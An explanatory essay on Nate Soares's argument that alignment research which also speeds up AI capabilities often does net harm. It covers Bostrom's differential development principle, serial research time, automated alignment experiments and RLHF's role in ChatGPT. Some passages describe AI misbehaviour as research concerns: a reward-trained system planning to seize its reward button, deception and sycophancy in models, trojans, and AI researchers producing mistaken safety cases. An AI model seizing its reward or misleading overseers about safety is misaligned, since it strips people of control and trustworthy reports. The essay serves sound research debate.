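# Nate Soares's "A note about differential technological development" and the dispute over alignment research that speeds up AI

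## Bostrom's principle of differential technological development

In his short essay "A note about differential technological development" (July 2022), Nate Soares rejects a common argument that work on artificial intelligence does good on net: "my research advances capabilities, but it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities". He thinks most research that people defend this way does more harm than good. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe.

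Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and capabilities research is work on making systems able to do more. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. The dispute arises from concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Soares expects AGI to be fatal for humanity if nobody knows how to align it, so in his view alignment research must succeed before anyone builds AGI. Estimates of when AGI will be built are called timelines, and research "shortens timelines" if it causes AGI to be built sooner.

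The essay appeared on 15 July 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, and nine days later on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Its original title included the label "PSA" (public service announcement). A reader who agreed with the content objected that the label should be reserved for straightforward and uncontroversial matters, and the current title omits it. LessWrong's moderators later featured the essay because many researchers and funders were asking when work that advances capabilities is acceptable if it also helps alignment.

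The title of Soares's essay refers to differential technological development, a principle that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named twenty years earlier. The body of the essay mentions the principle only once, in a parenthesis. Yet the defence that Soares rejects sounds very much like an application of it, and whether it is one depends on what the principle compares.

### Slowing the dangerous, speeding the protective

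Bostrom (2002) coined the term "differential technological development" in a policy section of *Existential Risks*, a survey of the disasters that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its potential. He argues that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it, because the world has many independent powers and little surveillance, and bans are imperfect. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for destructive robots that can copy themselves in the natural environment, because a single breach could be fatal. Bostrom argues that people can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Differential technological development means using that influence by "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial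 technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

Bostrom's main example is nanotechnology. He expected that mature nanotechnology would let people build bacterium-sized robots that feed on organic matter and multiply, and that such a robot would be considerably easier to make than a worldwide defence against it. Without intervention, the weapon would therefore come first, followed by a period of vulnerability. Bostrom wants defences in place before many independent powers can get the weapon, because a secret that many people share is extremely hard to contain. For biotechnology, he wants vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors early, and biological weapons as late as possible.

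Soares's essay links to an EA Forum summary, *Differential technological development*, which opens with Bostrom's 2019 restatement of the principle. In that version, Bostrom recommends slowing down harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk from nature or from other technologies.

In passages of *Superintelligence* (2014) that the same summary reprints, Bostrom answers the objection that holding back a feasible technology is futile because somebody will build it anyway. He is willing to grant a strong form of the premise, which he calls the technological completion conjecture: as long as research and development do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. But he argues that it still matters when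 a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that funders can affect all of these. He adds that scientists almost never raise this objection to an increase in their funding, though it would apply equally.

Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, looks to history in *Differential Technology Development* for evidence that the order in which technologies arrive matters. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If they had come first, he suggests, the New World would have escaped massive pandemics. His survey of attempts to hold technologies back is less encouraging. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has wide support, and interest in such weapons seems low, but the US government largely failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. None of the bans he examines was completely effective. They work best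 on technologies that need large and visible infrastructure or that few people want, and the demand for AI is immense. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, nonetheless finds Bostrom too quick to dismiss bans, because locks on a house are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar.

Like most alignment researchers, Sandberg concludes that a method of making powerful AI safe should be developed before powerful AI arrives, because disaster seems likely otherwise.

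### Which technologies are protective?

Applying the principle requires deciding which technologies are dangerous and which are protective, and Bostrom's own paper shows how unstable such decisions can be. In 2002 he listed superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would reduce other dangers, for instance by hastening the defence against hostile nanorobots.

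Nielsen, a physicist who has written a series of notes on technological risk, discusses this passage. By its reasoning, building superintelligence counted as differential technological development, a view he suspects few people would share now. He wonders how much the classification depends on which technologies people fear at the time. Around 2002, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, and the reverse is now true. The reasoning also has a gap, since a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make matters worse. Technologies that look purely defensive can be ambiguous in the same way. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would have protected the United States from attack, but many analysts feared that this protection would make an American first strike more likely.

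Nielsen accepts the principle in clear cases, such as flame-retardant building materials, which plainly reduce risk. He worries about long-range forecasts for new technologies, and wants independent and varied judges to re-evaluate them regularly. The defence that Soares rejects falls well short of that standard, since the person who forecasts that the project will be protective is usually the person who wants to carry it out.

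Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to turn Bostrom's few paragraphs into something that governments and research funders could use. Their version of the principle is about "relative timing": look for technologies that reduce the risk of other technologies, and change when each arrives. In a summary of the preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues set beside the risk-increasing technologies three kinds that can offset them:

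- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg's example is the electronic lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is.
- Substitute technologies give similar benefits with less risk, as clean energy does in place of fossil fuels.

Alignment research falls under safety technologies, which partly explains why the dispute arose. A safety technology is built into the thing it makes safer. A better way of getting an AI system to do what its makers want can also make the system more useful, in which case the same result counts as progress in both alignment and capabilities.

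Sandbrink and colleagues attach two conditions to differential technological development. People must be able to anticipate what a technology will do, and they must be able to affect its timing. The preprint describes both as "sometimes viable" and presents the approach as one lens among several, not as a replacement for wider governance of innovation. *Risk-sensitive innovation*, the peer-reviewed version of 2024, keeps both conditions but drops Bostrom's term, and it lists AI among the promising fields of application. But AI is also a highly general-purpose technology, and Sandberg, a co-author, writes in his own chapter that the approach is less likely to work for such technologies because their effects are hard to predict and mix good with harm.

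### Order of arrival and amounts of progress

All these versions of the principle concern the order in which technologies are developed. The EA Forum summary uses a thought experiment from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to show that speeding everything up together doesn't change that order. If the world of 1800 were magically replaced with the world of 1900, life in the nineteenth century would be much more pleasant, but in the long run all the same things would happen, a hundred years sooner.

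The defence that Soares rejects, which may be called the ratio argument, compares how much a project adds to alignment with how much it adds to capabilities. Bostrom's text offers some support for it. He writes in 2002 that developments that advance offence and defence equally are neutral from the point of view of security, which could be taken to imply that whatever advances defence more must be good. But "equally" needs a measure, and if the order in which technologies arrive is what matters, that measure has to be time.

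A small calculation, which comes from neither Bostrom nor Soares, shows how far apart amounts and times can be. Suppose that solving alignment takes A more units of progress and building AGI takes C more. Alignment normally advances s units a year and capabilities c units a year. Alignment will then be ready in A/s years and AGI in C/c years, and all is well if alignment comes first. Now add a project that contributes a units of alignment and k units of capabilities. The two dates become (A − a)/s and (C − k)/c. Alignment arrives a/s years earlier than it would have done, AGI arrives k/c years earlier, and alignment's lead over AGI changes by

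a/s − k/c.

The project helps only if a/s exceeds k/c. This condition doesn't depend on A or C, so it is the same whether AGI is five years away or fifty.

Soares quotes the ratio argument as "two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress", which makes a = 2 and k = 1. If alignment is a slow field (s = 1) and capabilities a fast one (c = 10), the project brings alignment forward by two years and AGI by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. If alignment was due in 20 years and AGI in 19, they are now due in 18 and 18.9 years, so the project has changed a fatal order, with AGI first, into a safe one.

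Let the speeds be s = 4 and c = 1, and the identical project brings alignment forward by half a year and AGI by a whole year. If alignment was due in 19 years and AGI in 19.3, the new dates are 18.5 and 18.3. A world that would have been ready is now too late, and the ratio was two to one in both cases. (Nobody knows the real dates to within a few months, of course. With uncertain dates, a gain or loss of lead shifts the probability that alignment comes first.)

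The loss k/c is the work that other people no longer have time to do when a project shortens timelines. It is easy to overlook because the project keeps its own alignment results whatever happens to timelines. The EA Forum post *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* describes the same effect in reverse. Where efforts to reduce a risk are already under way, delaying the dangerous technology "buys more time", so more of that work gets done before the technology arrives.

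Defenders of the ratio argument can fairly reply that capabilities research has far more people and money behind it than alignment research, so one project's contribution to capabilities may be negligible, and reality may look more like the case with c = 10. They can also repair the argument. As it stands, "two units for one" has hardly any meaning, because alignment and capabilities have no common unit, and halving the size of the alignment unit doubles the ratio. Measuring each field in years of its own normal progress fixes this. Then s and c are both 1, and comparing amounts gives the same answer as comparing dates. A project worth eighteen months of ordinary alignment research and six months of ordinary capabilities research passes the test, and Bostrom's principle seems to recommend it.

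Even in this form, the argument relies on the single quantity *a*. It assumes that all alignment progress is of one kind, so that results from any part of the field can be added together and a large enough total brings the finishing date forward. Soares disputes this, arguing that if part of the work takes a fixed amount of calendar time no matter how many people join it, eighteen months' worth of progress on the other parts may not bring the finishing date forward at all.

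## The argument from serial time

Soares argues from a deliberately simple model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (More realistically, he adds, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with 10% of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years come in four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

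The four long pieces have to run side by side, because one after another they would take a century. If AGI is 26 years away and work on all four starts now, they will finish with a year to spare. A project that completes all 900 person-years of the other work but brings AGI forward by two years would make AGI arrive in year 24, a year before the four pieces are finished. Soares calls the loss of those two years "a death sentence". The project would still pass almost any test based on amounts of progress, because it does nine tenths of the work of alignment.

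The ratio argument fails here because alignment is ready only when its last part is ready. The project completes a part that would not have been last, so alignment is finished no sooner and the two years are lost with no gain. Soares uses "serial time" for the calendar time that the long parts need, and "parallelizable" for work that more people can finish sooner.

A LessWrong reader restated the idea using stages that must be completed in order. If alignment has three stages and each takes at least five years, it needs at least 15 years. A project that shortens the current stage from eight years to seven, but also cuts timelines from 16 years to 14, would leave too little time for all three.

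The model is of little use for understanding real research unless three things are true. Some of the work that alignment needs must be serial. That work must also be the bottleneck, meaning the part that would otherwise finish last. And little time must remain once AGI is near, or researchers could leave the serial work until then. Soares argues that alignment needs serial work and that time will be short, but he mostly just asserts that serial work is the bottleneck.

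### Which research is serial?

Soares's clearest example of parallelizable work is "AI psychologizing". If people had built an artificial mind they could partly understand, and had good tools for looking inside it, enough researchers working together could figure out what it was thinking. He doubts that anyone will get that far in practice. His clearest example of serial work is research that needs a theory of minds or optimization, or the right concepts for thinking about them. Much current alignment research falls in between. As a rule of thumb, he treats work as more parallelizable the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave, and as more serial the more it depends on a good theoretical framework.

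Soares uses the history of science to argue that theory takes calendar time. He finds it hard to imagine Einstein's general relativity, or Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without someone spending several years alone reworking the basic concepts. He also sees a slower pattern in mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. A field grows up around concepts that are subtly wrong. The next generation learns enough from it to grasp the problem, is young enough to find a new approach, and replaces the old concepts with better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people work on it, and even 25 years seems fast to him.

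These are a few chosen cases from mathematics and physics. A commenter objected that such work is almost uniquely serial, whereas engineering goes much faster when more people join, as technological progress in wartime shows. Another participant replied that the cases were chosen deliberately, because nobody yet knows how to align AGI even in principle. On this view, the problem is not ready for engineers, though an enormous number of them could help once a framework exists. That may be right, but it assumes that alignment needs a new framework, and the history of relativity can't show whether it does.

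In February 2023, Soares added evidence from alignment research in a post, "AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack". Researchers would "stack" if a team four times as large finished in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each newcomer with the vision to start a promising research direction starts a different one. He names five such researchers, including Paul Christiano and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and sees no synergy between their programmes. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might double the speed of any one of them. Soares tried several ways to get research leaders to work in the same direction, but failed. If every approach would take 30 years to succeed, adding new ones would still leave the solution arriving 30 years after the first researcher started.

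Soares concedes that newcomers help a little because real approaches differ in length, but they might help a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that every approach eventually works and takes from 10 to 50 years, with all lengths equally likely. One researcher then needs 30 years on average, while the fastest of four working independently on different approaches needs an average of 18.

### Waiting until AGI is near

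Soares argues that the serial work can't wait through an invented dialogue with an "uncharacteristically conscientious capabilities researcher". The researcher says that alignment is hard partly because there is no artificial mind to study, that capabilities research will supply one, and that he or she is personally willing to pause on the brink of AGI. Soares answers that humanity will not have long by then, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time and the field seems likely to publish most of the critical insights before it learns to keep them private. He adds that cybersecurity is terrible and that excited people will convince themselves that it is fine to carry on. He expects a handful of years at best after the first rudimentary AGI.

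The researcher's better reply is that a few calendar years can contain a great many researcher-years. Once there is a misaligned mind to study, the researcher argues, the best scientists will turn to alignment, people will take the problem seriously, and there will be money in solving it. Soares doubts that the world would react so sensibly. Even if it did, he says, the plan would work only if alignment needed little serial labour.

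Soares is fairly confident that a large percentage of the people doing capabilities work on such grounds at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Facebook's AI laboratory are doing more harm than good. When a commenter regretted seeing Anthropic on the list, Soares explained that he had picked organisations where the belief that alignment must wait for an AGI seemed common. He added that Anthropic seemed to be doing the best at not advancing the public frontier.

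A harder objection from the same exchange is that some alignment research may be serial and yet unable to start until AI reaches a certain level. The commenter's example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. People can't make sense of the features that small networks learn from handwritten digits, but they can mostly interpret those that deep networks learn from large collections of photographs. If interpretability needs its own long sequence of discoveries, and some of them require better networks to study, then slowing capabilities research delays part of the serial work too. In a later discussion, a commenter who posts as 307th went further, arguing that theories about how future minds will think are bound to contain mistakes, and that nobody will find them without experiments on real systems.

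### The exception for agent foundations

Soares is more favourable to agent foundations research, though it too might advance capabilities. This is theoretical work on what goals, optimization and agency are, and it is largely independent of current AI systems. He would like more people to work on it, as long as they don't publish large advances that shorten timelines.

Soares gives four reasons. The alignment progress this work offers is much more serial than most of what the field produces. If it succeeded well enough to boost capabilities, he would also expect it to make headway on one central difficulty, namely that an AI system's abilities may carry over to new situations when its good behaviour does not. The people who do this work do not usually publish record benchmark scores, so he trusts them more to keep a dangerous result quiet. Most machine-learning researchers are looking elsewhere,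 so they would be slower to pick up a leaked insight.

The exception favours Soares's own organisation, MIRI, which has long specialised in such research. But he guesses that the research will not work, and he does not want everyone to switch to it. He also concedes in a footnote that when unusual research does shorten timelines, which is rare, it may shorten them by a lot, because nobody else was about to have the same idea.

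### What two lost years cost

Soares puts AGI 26 years away so that losing two years is fatal. If AGI were 40 years away, the same loss would do no harm in his model, and if it were 20 years away, the serial work would finish too late even without the loss.

This illustration, which is not Soares's, shows how much losing two years matters when the date of AGI is uncertain. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, and the serial part takes 25 years. The chance that the serial part is finished before AGI arrives is 25/40, or 62.5%. If every possible arrival date moves two years closer, the chance falls to 23/40, or 57.5%.

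Suppose also that the parallelizable part had an 80% chance of being ready, independently of the serial part. Before the trade, alignment as a whole then had a 0.625 × 0.8 = 50% chance of success. After the trade, its chance is 0.575 × p, where p is the new chance for the parallelizable part. The trade improves the overall chance only if p is above about 87%. Surprisingly, the project in Soares's own example meets this threshold, because it completes all the parallelizable work. That makes p 100% and raises the overall chance from 50% to 57.5%.

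Other assumptions favour Soares. If the parallelizable part already had a chance above 92%, serial work would be the bottleneck, and nothing could make up for the two years, because even certainty on the parallelizable part would leave the total chance lower than before. If AGI is instead due between 20 and 30 years from now, losing two years cuts the serial part's chance from 50% to 30%, and raising the parallelizable part's chance from 80% can't make up for that. But few projects shorten timelines by anything like two years. With the original spread of dates, a project that shortened them by two months would only have to raise the parallelizable part's chance from 80% to about 80.5% to compensate.

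The toy model shows that research with a good ratio can still do harm, but not that it usually does. That depends on how much serial time the research takes away and how likely the parallelizable work was to get done anyway.

### Objections to the premises

One commenter asked Soares for such numbers. The commenter argued that almost every action affects timelines, and that other effects often outweigh this one, such as changes in the attitudes of the people who will develop AI. The commenter cared most about the length of the period between understanding roughly how AGI will work and having strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of that period could be worth 0.5–1% of the future. Keeping working systems close to the limit of what is technically possible might lengthen it. Another reader asked why capabilities research by alignment-minded people would lengthen this period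 when it might bring its start and end forward equally.

307th illustrated the point about attitudes with an example. If the most worried 20% of capabilities researchers moved to alignment, timelines might lengthen by 5–10%, but everyone left in the field would be there partly because they didn't worry. The percentages are guesses, but the example shows how a project or a career could matter more through the people it influences than through the weeks it takes off timelines. 307th also thought that a single doctoral student's effect on timelines was about zero. Another participant replied that most people's expected effect on solving alignment is about zero too, so being small isn't enough reason to dismiss an effect.

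A commenter also disputed the need for serial work, finding the essay convincing only if success requires a comprehensive theory of alignment. A practical craft without rigorous foundations might be good enough for AI up to a certain level. People could then use the AI they had aligned to work out how to align the next, more capable generation before anyone built it, and so on. The commenter called this "alignment escape velocity". It requires capabilities to rise gradually, and probably also an agreement not to build anything more powerful than people know how to align. Soares expects far less time than this would require, so much of the disagreement is about how fast AI improves as it approaches and passes human level.

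Another reader applied the model to building AGI. If AGI also has a serial part and a parallelizable part, and the serial part is the bottleneck, then research that advances only the parallelizable part hardly shortens timelines, and dual-use alignment research would do much less harm than supposed. The same reader guessed that Soares thinks AGI needs few further serial years, if any. That would fit the view that developers can reach AGI mostly by scaling up current methods, in which case more researchers do bring it closer.

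### When AI does the research

Soares's figure of 25 serial years reflects how fast people think, train and retire. AI systems doing research could supply enormous amounts of parallelizable labour, and they might also do some of the serial work faster.

In standard growth models, enough researchers can make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, because no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Somebody has to find, build and test the improvements, probably over several rounds. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or "parallelization technology", the means of dividing work among many researchers and combining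 the results.

Automation's effect on the pace of progress then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing supply of AI researchers, progress accelerates as explosively as in the standard models. If it falls behind that supply but improves faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it can sustain only ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

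Trammell sees two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that experiments have serial depth, since a training run includes computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a run takes a technical advance such as faster chips. The second is that researchers have to coordinate. AI should do this much better than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. That would remove some of the obstacles Soares describes in the "stack" post. But copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If Soares is right that fields advance when newcomers see a problem differently, identical copies are poorly suited to the serial work, at least until developers learn to make them more varied.

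Experiments in which AI systems do research have so far gone best on work that can be done in parallel. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five agents running Anthropic's Claude to ten known failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and posted the result to a shared forum. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures.

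Twenty-eight experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also seem to build on each other's work. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum, the share of the gap that a team closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they ran each version only once.

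An early trial supports the idea that each generation of AI can pass a practical craft on to the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version then scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after its full alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that their results cover only failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure.

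If Soares is right about the bottleneck, even an unlimited supply of such work won't get alignment finished any sooner. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue instead that a shortage of human researchers holds alignment back, because the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Their agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. If the shortage is the bottleneck, AI labour would bring the finishing date forward.

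Choosing a direction is closer to what Soares means by serial work, and the evidence that AI can do it is weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers reach an estimated 77%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance. The test is small, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A LessWrong reader also estimated that the human judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, which fits Soares's view that the field still lacks shared concepts.

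AI does much better once somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended tasks typical of frontier AI development and measured how much serial computing their experiments needed. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best experts to reach the same score. So AI can already save serial time, at least in the kind of work that advances capabilities. Choosing an approach seems to be hard for AI outside alignment too. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals in four research areas with what researchers went on to publish. The proposals matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

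This difference could hurt alignment if more of its important problems lack a clear score. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on it is harder to get, since some failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also warn that if AI systems take over research that people can't check well, they could produce a convincing but mistaken case that a badly misaligned system is safe, even without intending sabotage.

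## How far alignment research advances capabilities

In Soares's model, a project does more harm the more it shortens timelines, so his argument needs evidence that alignment research shortens them noticeably. Most of the dispute has been about interpretability and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In 2026 it spread to attempts to make AI better at the reasoning that alignment research requires.

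People on all sides call such work "dual-use", a term with two meanings. In most fields it describes technology that people can use for good or bad ends, such as nuclear technology, which is used in both power stations and bombs. Alignment methods are dual-use in this sense. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that methods for preventing harmful output also suit censorship and manipulation. A government can use the same methods to train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas or about a massacre, and better alignment methods make both easier.

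The other meaning is acceleration, where the research helps somebody build more capable AI sooner, even if everyone who uses it means well. A more efficient network design, for example, may bring AGI closer in this way. Soares's argument concerns only acceleration, so it doesn't cover misuse such as a model that censors the news, which doesn't bring AGI closer.

### What a result unlocks next

Whether a result accelerates the wrong things depends on what other people do with it. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner illustrates this with a game in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, a 2023 LessWrong post. Players unlock technologies on a branching tree, and they go faster where they already have the prerequisites. A few of the technologies are superintelligent AIs, coloured yellow if beneficial and red if not. As soon as anyone unlocks one, the hastiest researchers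 start to build it, so the aim is to unlock a yellow one before a red one. Some of the other players want to unlock as much as possible, some want whatever makes money, and some rush for the nearest superintelligence of either colour.

In this game, a technology is good if being handed it would make yellow more likely to come first, given what the other players will do next. The same result can therefore be good in one research community and bad in another. Researchers usually judge dual use more locally, by whether a method improves both "alignment" and "capabilities" as they currently measure them. The ratio argument relies on these local measurements, which may have little to do with what the method makes possible two steps later. Steiner worries more about alignment research that helps create wholly new capabilities than about research that makes existing products 5% better.

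Alignment research is partly dual-use by nature, because a brilliant system that doesn't do what its user wants is useless. The resulting risk is partly limited, since a method of directing AI that is good enough to make dangerous AI feasible is presumably good enough for safe AI as well. Steiner mostly accepts this reasoning but argues that a system trained with a reward button could be an exception. It does valuable work while it is too stupid to do anything except please the person pressing the button, but once it is clever enough, it plans to take control of the button.

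Work on the intermediate goals of an alignment plan can also advance capabilities. A plan might need AI that copes with unusual inputs, and a company might use the work on that robustness but ignore the rest of the plan.

### RLHF and the success of ChatGPT

In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to give answers the second scores highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI as alignment research. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

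Christiano defended the work on RLHF in January 2023, arguing that it had mattered little to the commercial value of AI so far because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He thought RLHF would matter more over time, but that it would also become more likely that others would develop it. He also expected safety research in general to speed up AI only a little, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and adding researchers brings diminishing returns.

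A commenter found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release, since RLHF seemed to be the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

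Christiano answered that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues instead of using RLHF. He pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, trained by imitation, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. The difference between them seemed modest. But text-davinci-002 had learned from the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so the comparison is evidence about the value of reinforcement learning much more than the value of human ratings. The two models may also have had different training data, which would further weaken the comparison.

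Two pieces of news in February 2023 seemed to strengthen the commenter's case. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any consumer application before it, and the commenter raised their estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. Then Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly that the commenter called it "economically unviable". Its failure would show how valuable RLHF was if Microsoft had trained it by imitation instead, but that was another reader's guess.

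Christiano and the commenter disagreed less about the size of the effect than their tone suggested. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that range and guessed that such an increase could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks. The commenter thought the $10 billion was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

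Even ten weeks is a small loss in the toy calculation that spread the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over 40 years. But that calculation leaves out the commenter's other fear, that ChatGPT might have made competition between companies much fiercer. If it did, weeks of investment are the wrong way to measure the harm.

Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it achieved nothing for alignment, and if they wouldn't have, its effect on capabilities made it harmful. Christiano rejected both conclusions. He said that developing something sooner and in a different way matters, and is most of what anyone achieves in science. If the work did speed up capabilities, he said, that harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His logic is right, but it also means he can't dismiss the harm by saying that somebody else would have developed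 RLHF and still count the full benefit, since that argument reduces both to the effect of having RLHF earlier.

The LessWrong post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* accepts that RLHF is both alignment and capabilities research, but criticises it for producing too little alignment for the acceleration it causes. RLHF helps a lot with the alignment that a commercial product needs and much less with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. The post says the mistake is to count both as "alignment progress". It also predicts that people who join a company such as OpenAI to work on alignment will usually look for a project with a good ratio of alignment to acceleration, fail to find one, and settle for a ratio just good enough to tell their acquaintances a positive story.

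Steiner disputes Christiano's general reason for expecting small side effects. Alignment researchers may be outnumbered a thousand to one, but most AI researchers don't work on anything like AGI. ICML in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of that year's output on the subject. Many of the 50 were tricks for today's products, while an alignment researcher would choose the kind of robustness that matters for superintelligence. Steiner guesses that this effectively leaves about ten comparable papers. The argument is uncomfortable for alignment researchers because it implies that choosing work relevant to AGI also makes the side effects of that work more relevant to AGI.

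### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability research has not led to a product like ChatGPT, but in 2023 the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways it could still advance capabilities. It might produce an insight that directly improves networks, or it might give other researchers an idea for an improvement. Its tools might also shorten each round of trial and error, for instance by showing whether a model has learned a particular concept.

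They knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. But they found two capabilities papers that cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and the people who wrote them confirmed this.

An induction head is a small mechanism inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the latest word is "Ada", the head finds the word that followed the earlier "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. Because this works on names that were not in the training data, it helps explain how a model can learn new patterns from its prompt.

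The usual example in this dispute is Hyena, an architecture published in 2023. A transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Hyena replaces these comparisons with long filters that run over the text and multiplications that depend on its content, so its computation grows only a little faster than the length. Designs that needed less computation than transformers had tended to be bad at the kind of recall that induction heads perform, and knowing this gave their designers a specific goal. The Hyena paper cites the induction heads work among other interpretability research, but that doesn't prove the design would have come later without it. The commenter who raised the example said only that Hyena might allow much longer inputs if it worked as promised.

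Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks people exaggerate the problem. In May 2023 Soares published *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, addressed to people who push the frontier for its own sake, not to alignment researchers who occasionally do so as a side effect. When a commenter claimed that safety and capabilities research can't be separated, Hendrycks replied that researchers can separate them by measuring how a method changes a model's general performance and how it changes a safety score, such as the detection of trojans (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off). He said that in various areas of safety research, general performance doesn't change. He said transparency research had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" and challenged the commenter to name one substantial advance that it had decisively influenced.

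Measurement would at least replace the private judgement that Hendrycks complains about, in which researchers ask others to trust their intuitions about net benefit. But his test only compares a model before and after applying a method to it. The discovery of induction heads would have passed, because it improved no model's score when Anthropic published it. Its effect came through people who read about it and built something else. Another commenter on Soares's request suspected that safety evaluations had a similar effect, and that the programmers behind AutoGPT, which lets GPT-4 pursue a goal through a series of steps on its own, may have got the idea from reading about tests of whether GPT-4 was dangerous. Others were building such tools anyway, so the commenter guessed that this made no more than a few weeks' difference.

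Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, expects much larger effects if the field succeeds. He thinks aligning AI and detecting deception require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2 (a model from 2019). He sees little sign that current architectures, which people found largely by guesswork, are close to the best that the hardware and data allow, so he thinks anyone with that much understanding could probably improve on them enormously. Hobbhahn and Chan also thought it likely that interpretability's effect on capabilities grows in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. If so, a lack of capabilities advances from interpretability so far would mainly reflect the field's limited progress.

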